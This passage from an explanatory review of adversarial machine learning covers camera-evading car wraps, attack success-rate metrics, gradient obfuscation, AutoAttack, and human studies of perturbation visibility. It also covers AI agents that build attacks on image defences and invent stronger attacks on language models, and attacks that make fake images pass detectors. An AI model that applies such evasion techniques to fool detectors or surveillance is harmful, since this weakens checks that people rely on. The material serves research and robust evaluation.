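Some people now use adversarial patterns to avoid surveillance. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen tested a pattern from his noRecognition project on a 2009 Toyota Yaris. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, wrapped the Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. They wanted to stop the camera's software from recognising the Yaris as a vehicle, although the car would still appear in the footage.

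Swearingen said the test had "proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes those tests as digital, so they are weak evidence of how a printed wrap performs outdoors. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that the Def Con demonstration was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

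The video made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a photo only when its confidence is at least 75%. It still detected the car with the pattern on its body, and at times the wrap seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

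Covering the windows hides features that a detector may use to recognise a car, so a plain wrap might have had some of the same effect. Carscoops mentions no comparison with a plain wrap and gives no success rate over repeated passes. The reported results show that a fully covered car can avoid detection by one camera, but not how much the pattern contributed.

Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the project. By the end of August, a crowdfunding campaign for noRecognition clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Schappert reports in *Fighting Flock* (2026) that other people are trying AI-generated patterns against Flock's cameras. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a less conspicuous method, a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but disrupts the software.

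### Harm outside research

None of these sources reports an accident or injury caused by an adversarial example outside research. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a collision between a self-driving Uber car and a pedestrian in Arizona, but as examples of unreliable vision systems, not of attacks. The attacks they describe on signs, lanes and sensors are research demonstrations, as are the tests on voice assistants.

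The evidence that attackers use adversarial examples is better for image files, as with the phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues cite, than for physical attacks. A physical attack on a car could be harder to identify afterwards, because cars sometimes fail to detect unaltered signs too.

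## How success rates are measured and compared

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. Researchers could describe this result with several numbers:

- The attack succeeds on 75% of the images that the model first got right (600 of 800).
- The error rate under attack is 80%, because the 200 images that the model already got wrong count too.
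- Robust accuracy is 20%.
- If the attack also moves 120 of those 200 images from one wrong label to another, it has changed the model's answer for 720 images, or 72%.

Papers use the name "attack success rate" for more than one of these. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, define it as one minus robust accuracy, which gives 80% here. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions of a successful attack: the model's new answer differs from its old answer, from the true label of the original image, or from the true label of the altered image. The definitions agree when the model was right to begin with and the alteration doesn't change the true label, but they can disagree about the other 200 images.

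A useless classifier can also have a low attack success rate. One that answers "cat" for every picture is right on only 10% of a test set with ten equally sized classes, but attacks on it have a success rate of 0% because they can't change its answers. Tekeste and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report accuracy both with and without an attack.

### What has to match

Even with the same definition, two rates are comparable only if the tests match in several other ways. Results on images show how much each one matters:

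| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget and norm | An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 61.6% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 14.2% at twice that budget |
| Target model | M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of image pairs against Grok 4.7 and 60% against GPT-6 Astra |
| Goal | The 3D-printed turtle passed as a rifle in 82% of photographs, and as something other than a turtle in 98% |
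| Access | One fixed Perlin noise pattern fooled Inception v3 on at least 65% of images, and patterns tuned to each image with the model's scores on 91.6% |
| Steps or queries | The bandit attack succeeded on 36.7% of images with at most 100 queries each, and on 96.9% without that cap |
| Denominator | The attack on 1,000 images succeeds 75% or 80% of the time |

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks varies between studies. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet, making the classifier choose a random wrong class took a change three times as large as causing the easiest error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a much smaller gap, which narrowed as the images got larger.

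The number of test images matters too. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of hardened models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a CIFAR-10 model with 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In their tutorial, the same model scores only 52.0% under a weaker version of AutoAttack that needs less compute. The weaker attack looks stronger because the tutorial uses just 50 images, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

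For speech, researchers must choose whether to count words or sentences. If a recogniser always gets exactly one word of a five-word target phrase wrong, the word error rate against the target is 20%, but the attack never produces the whole phrase. A low word error rate means the attack succeeded if the reference text is the attacker's phrase, but failed if the reference text is what the speaker said.

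The success rate of a physical attack can be measured per video frame or per complete drive past the target. The two rates can differ because a car may still stop for a sign that its detector misses in most frames.

### Defences that hide their gradients

A low success rate can mean that a model is robust or that the attack was weak. Defensive distillation, for example, looked strong because it hid the gradients that earlier attacks needed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which came about in three ways:

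- The gradient may be missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect, so the slope is zero. The attacker runs the defence normally, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence barely changes the picture, the attacker can compute the gradient as if it had done nothing, as in the attack that adapted images to a printer.
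- The gradient may be random, for instance because the defence resizes each image by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is expectation over transformation.
- The gradient may shrink to nothing or grow out of control, because the defence passes the image through a network many times. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and searches over z instead. The gradient then no longer has to pass through the repeated steps.

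Athalye and colleagues used these methods, within each defence's own budget, to reduce the accuracy of four of the seven defences to 0% and of two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against attacks with about half the budget.

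Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of hidden gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images, although the attacker could replace the whole picture.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

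Each of the five signs shows that an attack is performing worse than it should. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still hide its gradients.

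### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence also have to choose the attack's settings, and a poor choice makes the defence look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that choice. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

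1. Self-tuning projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, which may suit some models badly. This version starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
2. The same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
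3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses gradients, but has worked on some models that mask them.
4. Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the ratio is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin also avoids the softmax, but its value changes with the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using the margin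 left some models with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using the ratio, and never left a model with accuracy more than 5 points lower.

Using four different attacks helps because each can fail badly alone. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on four CIFAR-10 models, in per cent. Model 1 is Mądry and colleagues' network, and the others are defences from 2020:

| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
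|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

Model 2 would have seemed almost unbreakable if it had been tested with only the cross-entropy loss. FAB found no adversarial examples on model 3. The attack that doesn't use gradients did best on that model, which is one sign of hidden gradients.

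Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that had restarted PGD 180 times and needed far more computation. The most robust defences used variants of adversarial training.

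### Attacks designed for one defence

A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence, and developers may, knowingly or not, tune a defence until AutoAttack fails. An adaptive attack avoids these problems because the attacker designs it around a particular defence. RobustBench treats the two as complementary, since adaptive attacks can reveal weaknesses that AutoAttack misses but take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

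*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on web-shop pages that AI agents read as images, which show how much accuracy can depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it, but accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker knew and worked around it. Adding random noise to the image as a defence gave similar results, 39.6% and 12.1%. The margins of error are wide, for example 1.7% to 16.7% for the 8.3% figure, but they do not explain a drop this large.

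### AttackBench

Comparisons of attacks have the same problems as tests of defences. Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they often give the earlier attacks fewer steps or test them on different models. Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original developers. They ran the attacks on up to five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, and AttackBench kept the smallest successful change to the image from each run.

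For every image, Cinà and colleagues also recorded the smallest change that any of the attacks found. They treated these changes as the work of a single ideal attack, and scored each real attack by how close it came:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image. A is the area under the real attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the ideal attack.

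In the earlier example of four correctly classified images, the smallest changes that fool the model have sizes 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 0.9, and A* is the average of the four sizes, 0.425. If another attack finds changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first three images and fails on the last, that failure counts as 0.9, so A is 0.5. The attack's optimality is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.425), or 84%. The final score is the attack's average optimality over all the models. Because the score covers every budget up to ε₀, researchers can use it to compare attacks that work within a fixed budget with attacks that minimise the change.

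On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored highest for L0 (98.4%), DDN for L2 (92.9%), and the targeted version of self-tuning PGD for L-infinity (97.6%). The same three attacks led on ImageNet. FGSM scored 62.9% for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. One version of DeepFool scored only 40.6% for L2, though it was about 13 times as fast as DDN. No attack reached 100%, so combining several still finds smaller changes than any one alone.

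An attack's score also depended heavily on its implementation. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original self-tuning PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored 25.6%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. For the L-infinity norm on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the logits ratio.

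Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Another attack, BB, succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on how much it could change them, which suggests that the search failed, not that the models were robust. A researcher who tested a defence with one of these faulty or badly configured versions would overestimate the defence's robustness.

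### The most robust models

RobustBench ranks hardened models by their robust accuracy. It accepts only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no search inside the model, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The table combines a May 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking with the leaders on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in July 2026, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives them. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. All budgets are L-infinity limits, and the last column follows from the two before it:

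| Data and budget | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

An attacker with full access therefore fools the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on every image, but fools the best hardened one on only about a fifth of the images it normally classifies correctly. Attacks on the best hardened ImageNet model succeed about as often, but with half the budget. Most hardened models are less robust than these two. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison, average accuracy falls from 87.5% to 53.4% under attack, an attack success rate of about 39%.

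Bunzel ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10 than Croce and colleagues do, giving it 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list that model at 73.1% in RobustBench, probably because RobustBench shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, including by adaptive attacks.

Hardening also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The top-ranked hardened model on CIFAR-10 is almost 6 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and the one on ImageNet is 12 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the ranking in July 2026 dated from 2024, so progress there has slowed or moved elsewhere.

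### Attacks built by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so several groups have tested whether AI agents can build them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 implementations of published image defences, with the flaws of real research code, and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on those images falls below half its normal level.

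A perfect score may be impossible under this threshold. AutoAttack is a strong attack, but it would not count as breaking Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because it lowers the network's accuracy from 87.1% to 44.0%, which is just above half of the normal level.

In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences but only 6 of the 51 real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 course defences and 11 real ones. Carlini and colleagues had split the task into four steps, which shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out FGSM on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. It never found a way around hidden gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that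 version did not contain.

Later agents did better. The July 2025 ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course versions. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. Agents have also begun to invent attacks as well as apply known ones. *Claudini* reports that agents with access to more than 30 published attacks on language models devised better ones, though this does not show how well they would do on images or sound.

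*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to combine three existing image attacks: Carlini and Wagner's attack, the saliency-map attack and the warping attack stAdv. The agents study the picture, adjust each attack's settings and mix the resulting perturbations. Lee and colleagues tested ARMOR on 710 fake images, using two deepfake detectors as surrogates and a third, a vision transformer, as the target. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, ARMOR caused the target to classify 39.6% of the fakes as real, compared with 19.6% for a version of AutoAttack's PGD.

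This comparison favours ARMOR in two ways. First, its agents use the target's scores to choose the mixture, although Lee and colleagues describe the target as blind. The PGD attack was built only on the surrogates. Second, AutoAttack is meant to test a model directly, not to produce examples that transfer. The results for the weaker baselines are also doubtful. Lee and colleagues list Square Attack twice, with success rates of 0.0% and 97.6% on the same ResNet-50, so at least one version probably ran far below full strength. The detectors were ordinary, so the result does not show that the agents can break hardened models.

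## How perceptibility is measured and compared

A success rate means little unless someone also checks how much the attack changed. Papers often describe their changes as imperceptible. That word can stand for at least four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can detect the change | Show both versions and ask which one is altered | The faintest noise, sound below the masking threshold, infrared light |
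| People notice it only beside the original | Show one version and ask whether it is altered | Most bounded and minimal noise, smooth warps |
| People notice it but suspect nothing | Give no warning and see whether anyone objects | Recoloured photographs, slight tilts, commands hidden in songs, patterned glasses, graffiti-like stickers |
| The meaning survives | Ask what the picture shows or the speaker says | Changes to a few pixels, strong noise, large rotations, patches, music that blocks a wake word |

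A change that nobody can detect also satisfies the other three claims. A change can be unsuspicious without preserving the meaning, as when someone neatly redraws a "3" as a "5". A change can also look very odd while preserving the meaning, like the toaster patch beside the banana. The definition based on a person's label requires only that the meaning stay the same.

Researchers do not always test what they claim about perceptibility. Xiao and colleagues, for example, asked people which of two photographs looked more realistic, which measures whether their warps look natural rather than whether people can detect them.

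### The argument from small norms

Most papers on image attacks test none of these claims on people. They assume that an attacker needs a change people cannot see, and that the changes people cannot see are the ones with a small norm. If both assumptions hold, a model that withstands every change with a small norm is secure.

Gilmer and colleagues dispute the first premise. When an attacker hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement, stealth matters only if someone is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who does not mind the spoken reply probably does not mind if the advertisement sounds odd.

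The second premise is that invisible changes always have small norms and that changes with small norms are always invisible. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that both claims are false. Shifting an image by one pixel is enough to refute the first, because the change can be invisible and still have a large norm. They also cite two small photographs that looked much the same after a slight rotation and shift, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, at least one of them by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

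To test the latter, they ran online experiments with 399 people, who each chose one of ten labels for 25 small pictures. Some participants saw unaltered pictures, and others saw pictures altered to fool one of Mądry and colleagues' hardened networks. The rest saw changes of about the same size that were meant to mislead people too. For L0, a researcher made these by hand in a photo editor. For the other norms, an attack program made the pictures look as unlike the originals as it could. The table shows how often people chose the correct label, in per cent:

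| Norm and size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2, length 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91 | 79 | 36 |

People therefore read nearly all the digits correctly or nearly none, even though about the same number of pixels had been changed in both cases. They were also confident when wrong, rating their certainty at 4.19 out of 5 on the hand-edited digits.

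Both CIFAR-10 budgets were large. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is about 35 times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might make it impossible to mislead people. Their results show that a norm limit does not by itself guarantee that people will still read a picture correctly, but not whether people would misread CIFAR-10 pictures at the budgets most papers use.

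Some norms suit a particular task better than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. One "7" and "9" differed in 91 pixels, with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of the "7" by 0.12 gives an L2 distance of 3.36, so under both L0 and L2 the faintly noisy "7" is further from the original than the "9" is. L-infinity gives a more sensible ranking, with distances of 0.12 for the noisy "7" and 0.996 for the "9". Goodfellow adds that L0 can do better in other cases.

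### Other measures for images

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared change per value (MSE) in decibels. With values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is higher when the change to an image is smaller. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30 dB. For images of the same size, PSNR ranks changes exactly as L2 distance does, so it has the same faults.

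The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images x and y in small windows and averages the results. For each window, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ measures how closely the two patterns vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM tolerates an even change in brightness better than L2 does, but it still compares pixels at fixed positions. Sharif and colleagues report that a photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 after a slight rotation and shift. A noisy copy of a portrait scored 0.87, while a copy in which they had swapped the actor's face for another actor's scored higher, at 0.95.

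LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a trained neural network and compares the activity in its layers. It can detect changes in texture and shape that pixel measures miss, but an attacker can follow its gradient as with any other neural network. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes attacks on detectors that compress and rebuild an image, then use LPIPS to compare the result with the original. A low distance suggests that an AI system made the image. Perturbations of at most 10/255 raised the distance enough that fake images passed as real much more often. The attack also disrupted the rebuilding step, so the results do not show how much of the failure was due to LPIPS.

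Colour distances, such as the one Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D-printed turtle, measure how different two colours look but don't account for what has changed colour. A change to green or yellow can be plausible on a wall but not on a face, although the colour distance may be the same.

### Measures and listening tests for sound

The signal-to-noise ratio of a recording depends on the total energy of the noise, regardless of when the noise occurs. If a clip contains one second of speech and one second of silence, a burst of noise gives the same ratio in either half, but it may be harder to hear during the speech, which can mask it.

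Perceptual quality scores such as PESQ use a model of hearing to predict how listeners would rate a recording. Engineers designed PESQ to measure faults caused by telephone lines and speech compression, so it may misjudge noise that an attacker has optimised.

Listening tests avoid this problem if listeners are asked the right question. In an ABX test, a person hears the original, the altered version, and then one of the two again, and says which it was. Someone who cannot hear the change is right about half the time. In other tests, people rate the sound quality or write down what they hear.

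Schönherr and colleagues tested what people understood. None of their listeners could make out the hidden commands, and the listeners understood the original speech as well as before. But people can miss a hidden command and still hear noise. Qin and colleagues tested whether people noticed the change itself, comparing their perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's.

### Viewing studies of noise and patches

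Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could detect M-Attack-V2, the transfer attack on commercial vision-language models. They showed people 50 images one at a time, half of them altered, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, people flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%.

Most altered images therefore went unflagged, even though participants were looking for them. But the noise was sometimes detectable, since participants flagged altered images more often than unaltered ones. Across all images, they were right 70% of the time at the larger noise budget and 60% at the smaller, compared with 50% for guessing.

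*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a similar result for noise designed to protect photographs of people from misuse by image generators. For each budget, volunteers saw 30 pairs of face photographs and tried to pick the altered one. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. The pictures and perturbations differed from those in the M-Attack-V2 study, so the close agreement at 8/255 may be a coincidence.

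Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks, all limited to 16/255. Each of ten participants saw ten images from each attack and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed:

| Attack | Share of its images picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

These figures can only rank the attacks, not give detection rates, because participants believed that half of the images were clean when all 40 were altered, and the rules forced the average share picked as altered to be 50%. They still show that a shared L-infinity budget does little to determine what people see. L2 does not explain the ranking either, because SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger by that measure than AnyAttack's, but people picked them much less often.

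The answer options given to participants can also change the result. *IAP* (2025) presents a faint adversarial patch and compares it with an ordinary one. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, each saw 20 pairs of images, one altered and one clean. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs with the ordinary patch and 4.2% with the faint one. They could also answer that both images looked clean. If they had been forced to choose, those who saw no difference would have scored about 50% by guessing, so the 4.2% is not comparable with the 60.8% for faces.

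### Attacks without a norm limit

Attacks that recolour or redraw a picture are not limited by a norm, so their developers have to show in some other way that the result looks real. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Three attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, without seeing them as pairs, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers excluded people who failed checks for colour vision, comprehension or attention.

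An ordinary significance test cannot establish that two sets of images look equally real, because it may miss a difference when there are too few viewers. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. They would count an attack as imperceptible only if the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.2 points between the average ratings. None of the six came close:

| Attack | Method | Real photographs | Altered images | Gap | Success on the classifier |
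|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |

People noticed these changes without seeing the originals beside them, which contradicts earlier papers' claims of imperceptibility. However, the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary network would. The participants also knew that some images were modified, and someone scrolling past the same images might not notice the changes.

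Fazlija and colleagues compared viewers' ratings of individual images with 15 automatic measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and found that none tracked human judgement reliably across the attacks. The most consistent, a neural quality score called TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated at least 88% of the altered images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. The researchers suggest using such a model for a first check, which costs about $5 per attack, compared with $293 for a human study.

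### Does success depend on visibility?

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) compared attack success with image quality on medical images of tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They tested 3,500 configurations of seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Success had almost no correlation with SSIM (−0.11), PSNR (−0.04) or L2 (0.03). They conclude that success rate alone is not an adequate measure of risk, and that researchers should also report the size and visibility of the change.

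That advice is sound, but the correlations are weak evidence for it because success hardly varied with the budget. For attacks transferred between convolutional networks, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the budget grew 16-fold, so there was almost no variation for the quality measures to correlate with. This is probably because Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a success, and a network guessing at random among seven skin conditions would misclassify about 86% of images without any attack.

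An attack's success depends on its perturbation budget when the model works properly, as M-Attack-V2's results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 show. Similarly, among the six attacks in *SCOOTER*, those that fooled the classifier more often tended to be easier to spot. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, and Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between success and imperceptibility in their results.

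### Perturbations that sway people

Adversarial noise can push people towards the attacker's chosen answer, although researchers usually assume that it either goes unnoticed or merely makes a picture look worse. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples that fool both human and computer vision*, built perturbations using several networks at once and showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong class favoured by the noise more often than they did when the same noise was upside down. The upside-down noise was just as strong, so poorer image quality alone cannot explain the difference. Sharif and colleagues note that the perturbations were larger than those in most attacks.

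Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The bias was small and measured in a forced choice, and participants would still have named the object correctly, so the altered pictures remain adversarial examples. However, a perturbation that people do not consciously notice can still affect their judgement.

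### Large changes that leave the answer the same

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack. The attacker changes the image by at least a given amount while keeping the model's original answer. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label, and whenever the image comes closer to the original than the minimum distance, the attacker moves it back out to that distance.

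On CIFAR-10, the attacked ResNet-18 kept giving the original label with almost 100% confidence while the pictures dissolved into coloured noise. Borji also asked five people to name the objects, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer:

| L2 length of the change | Network correct | People correct | People correct, random noise of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | – |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
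| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

The pilot included only 260 judgements, and the 8% is based on just 12 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain. Random noise hid the objects about as well as the optimised noise did, which suggests that people fail simply because there is so much noise. An independently trained network also failed on many of the pictures, classifying 48.5% correctly at a length of 16.

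These images fail the person's-label test because most viewers can no longer tell what they show. They resemble fooling images, but they start from a real photograph. They differ from Tramèr and colleagues' edited digits, where a small change gave the picture a new meaning. The reversed attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially trained network, even though that network resisted small perturbations well enough to keep 45% accuracy under ordinary PGD.
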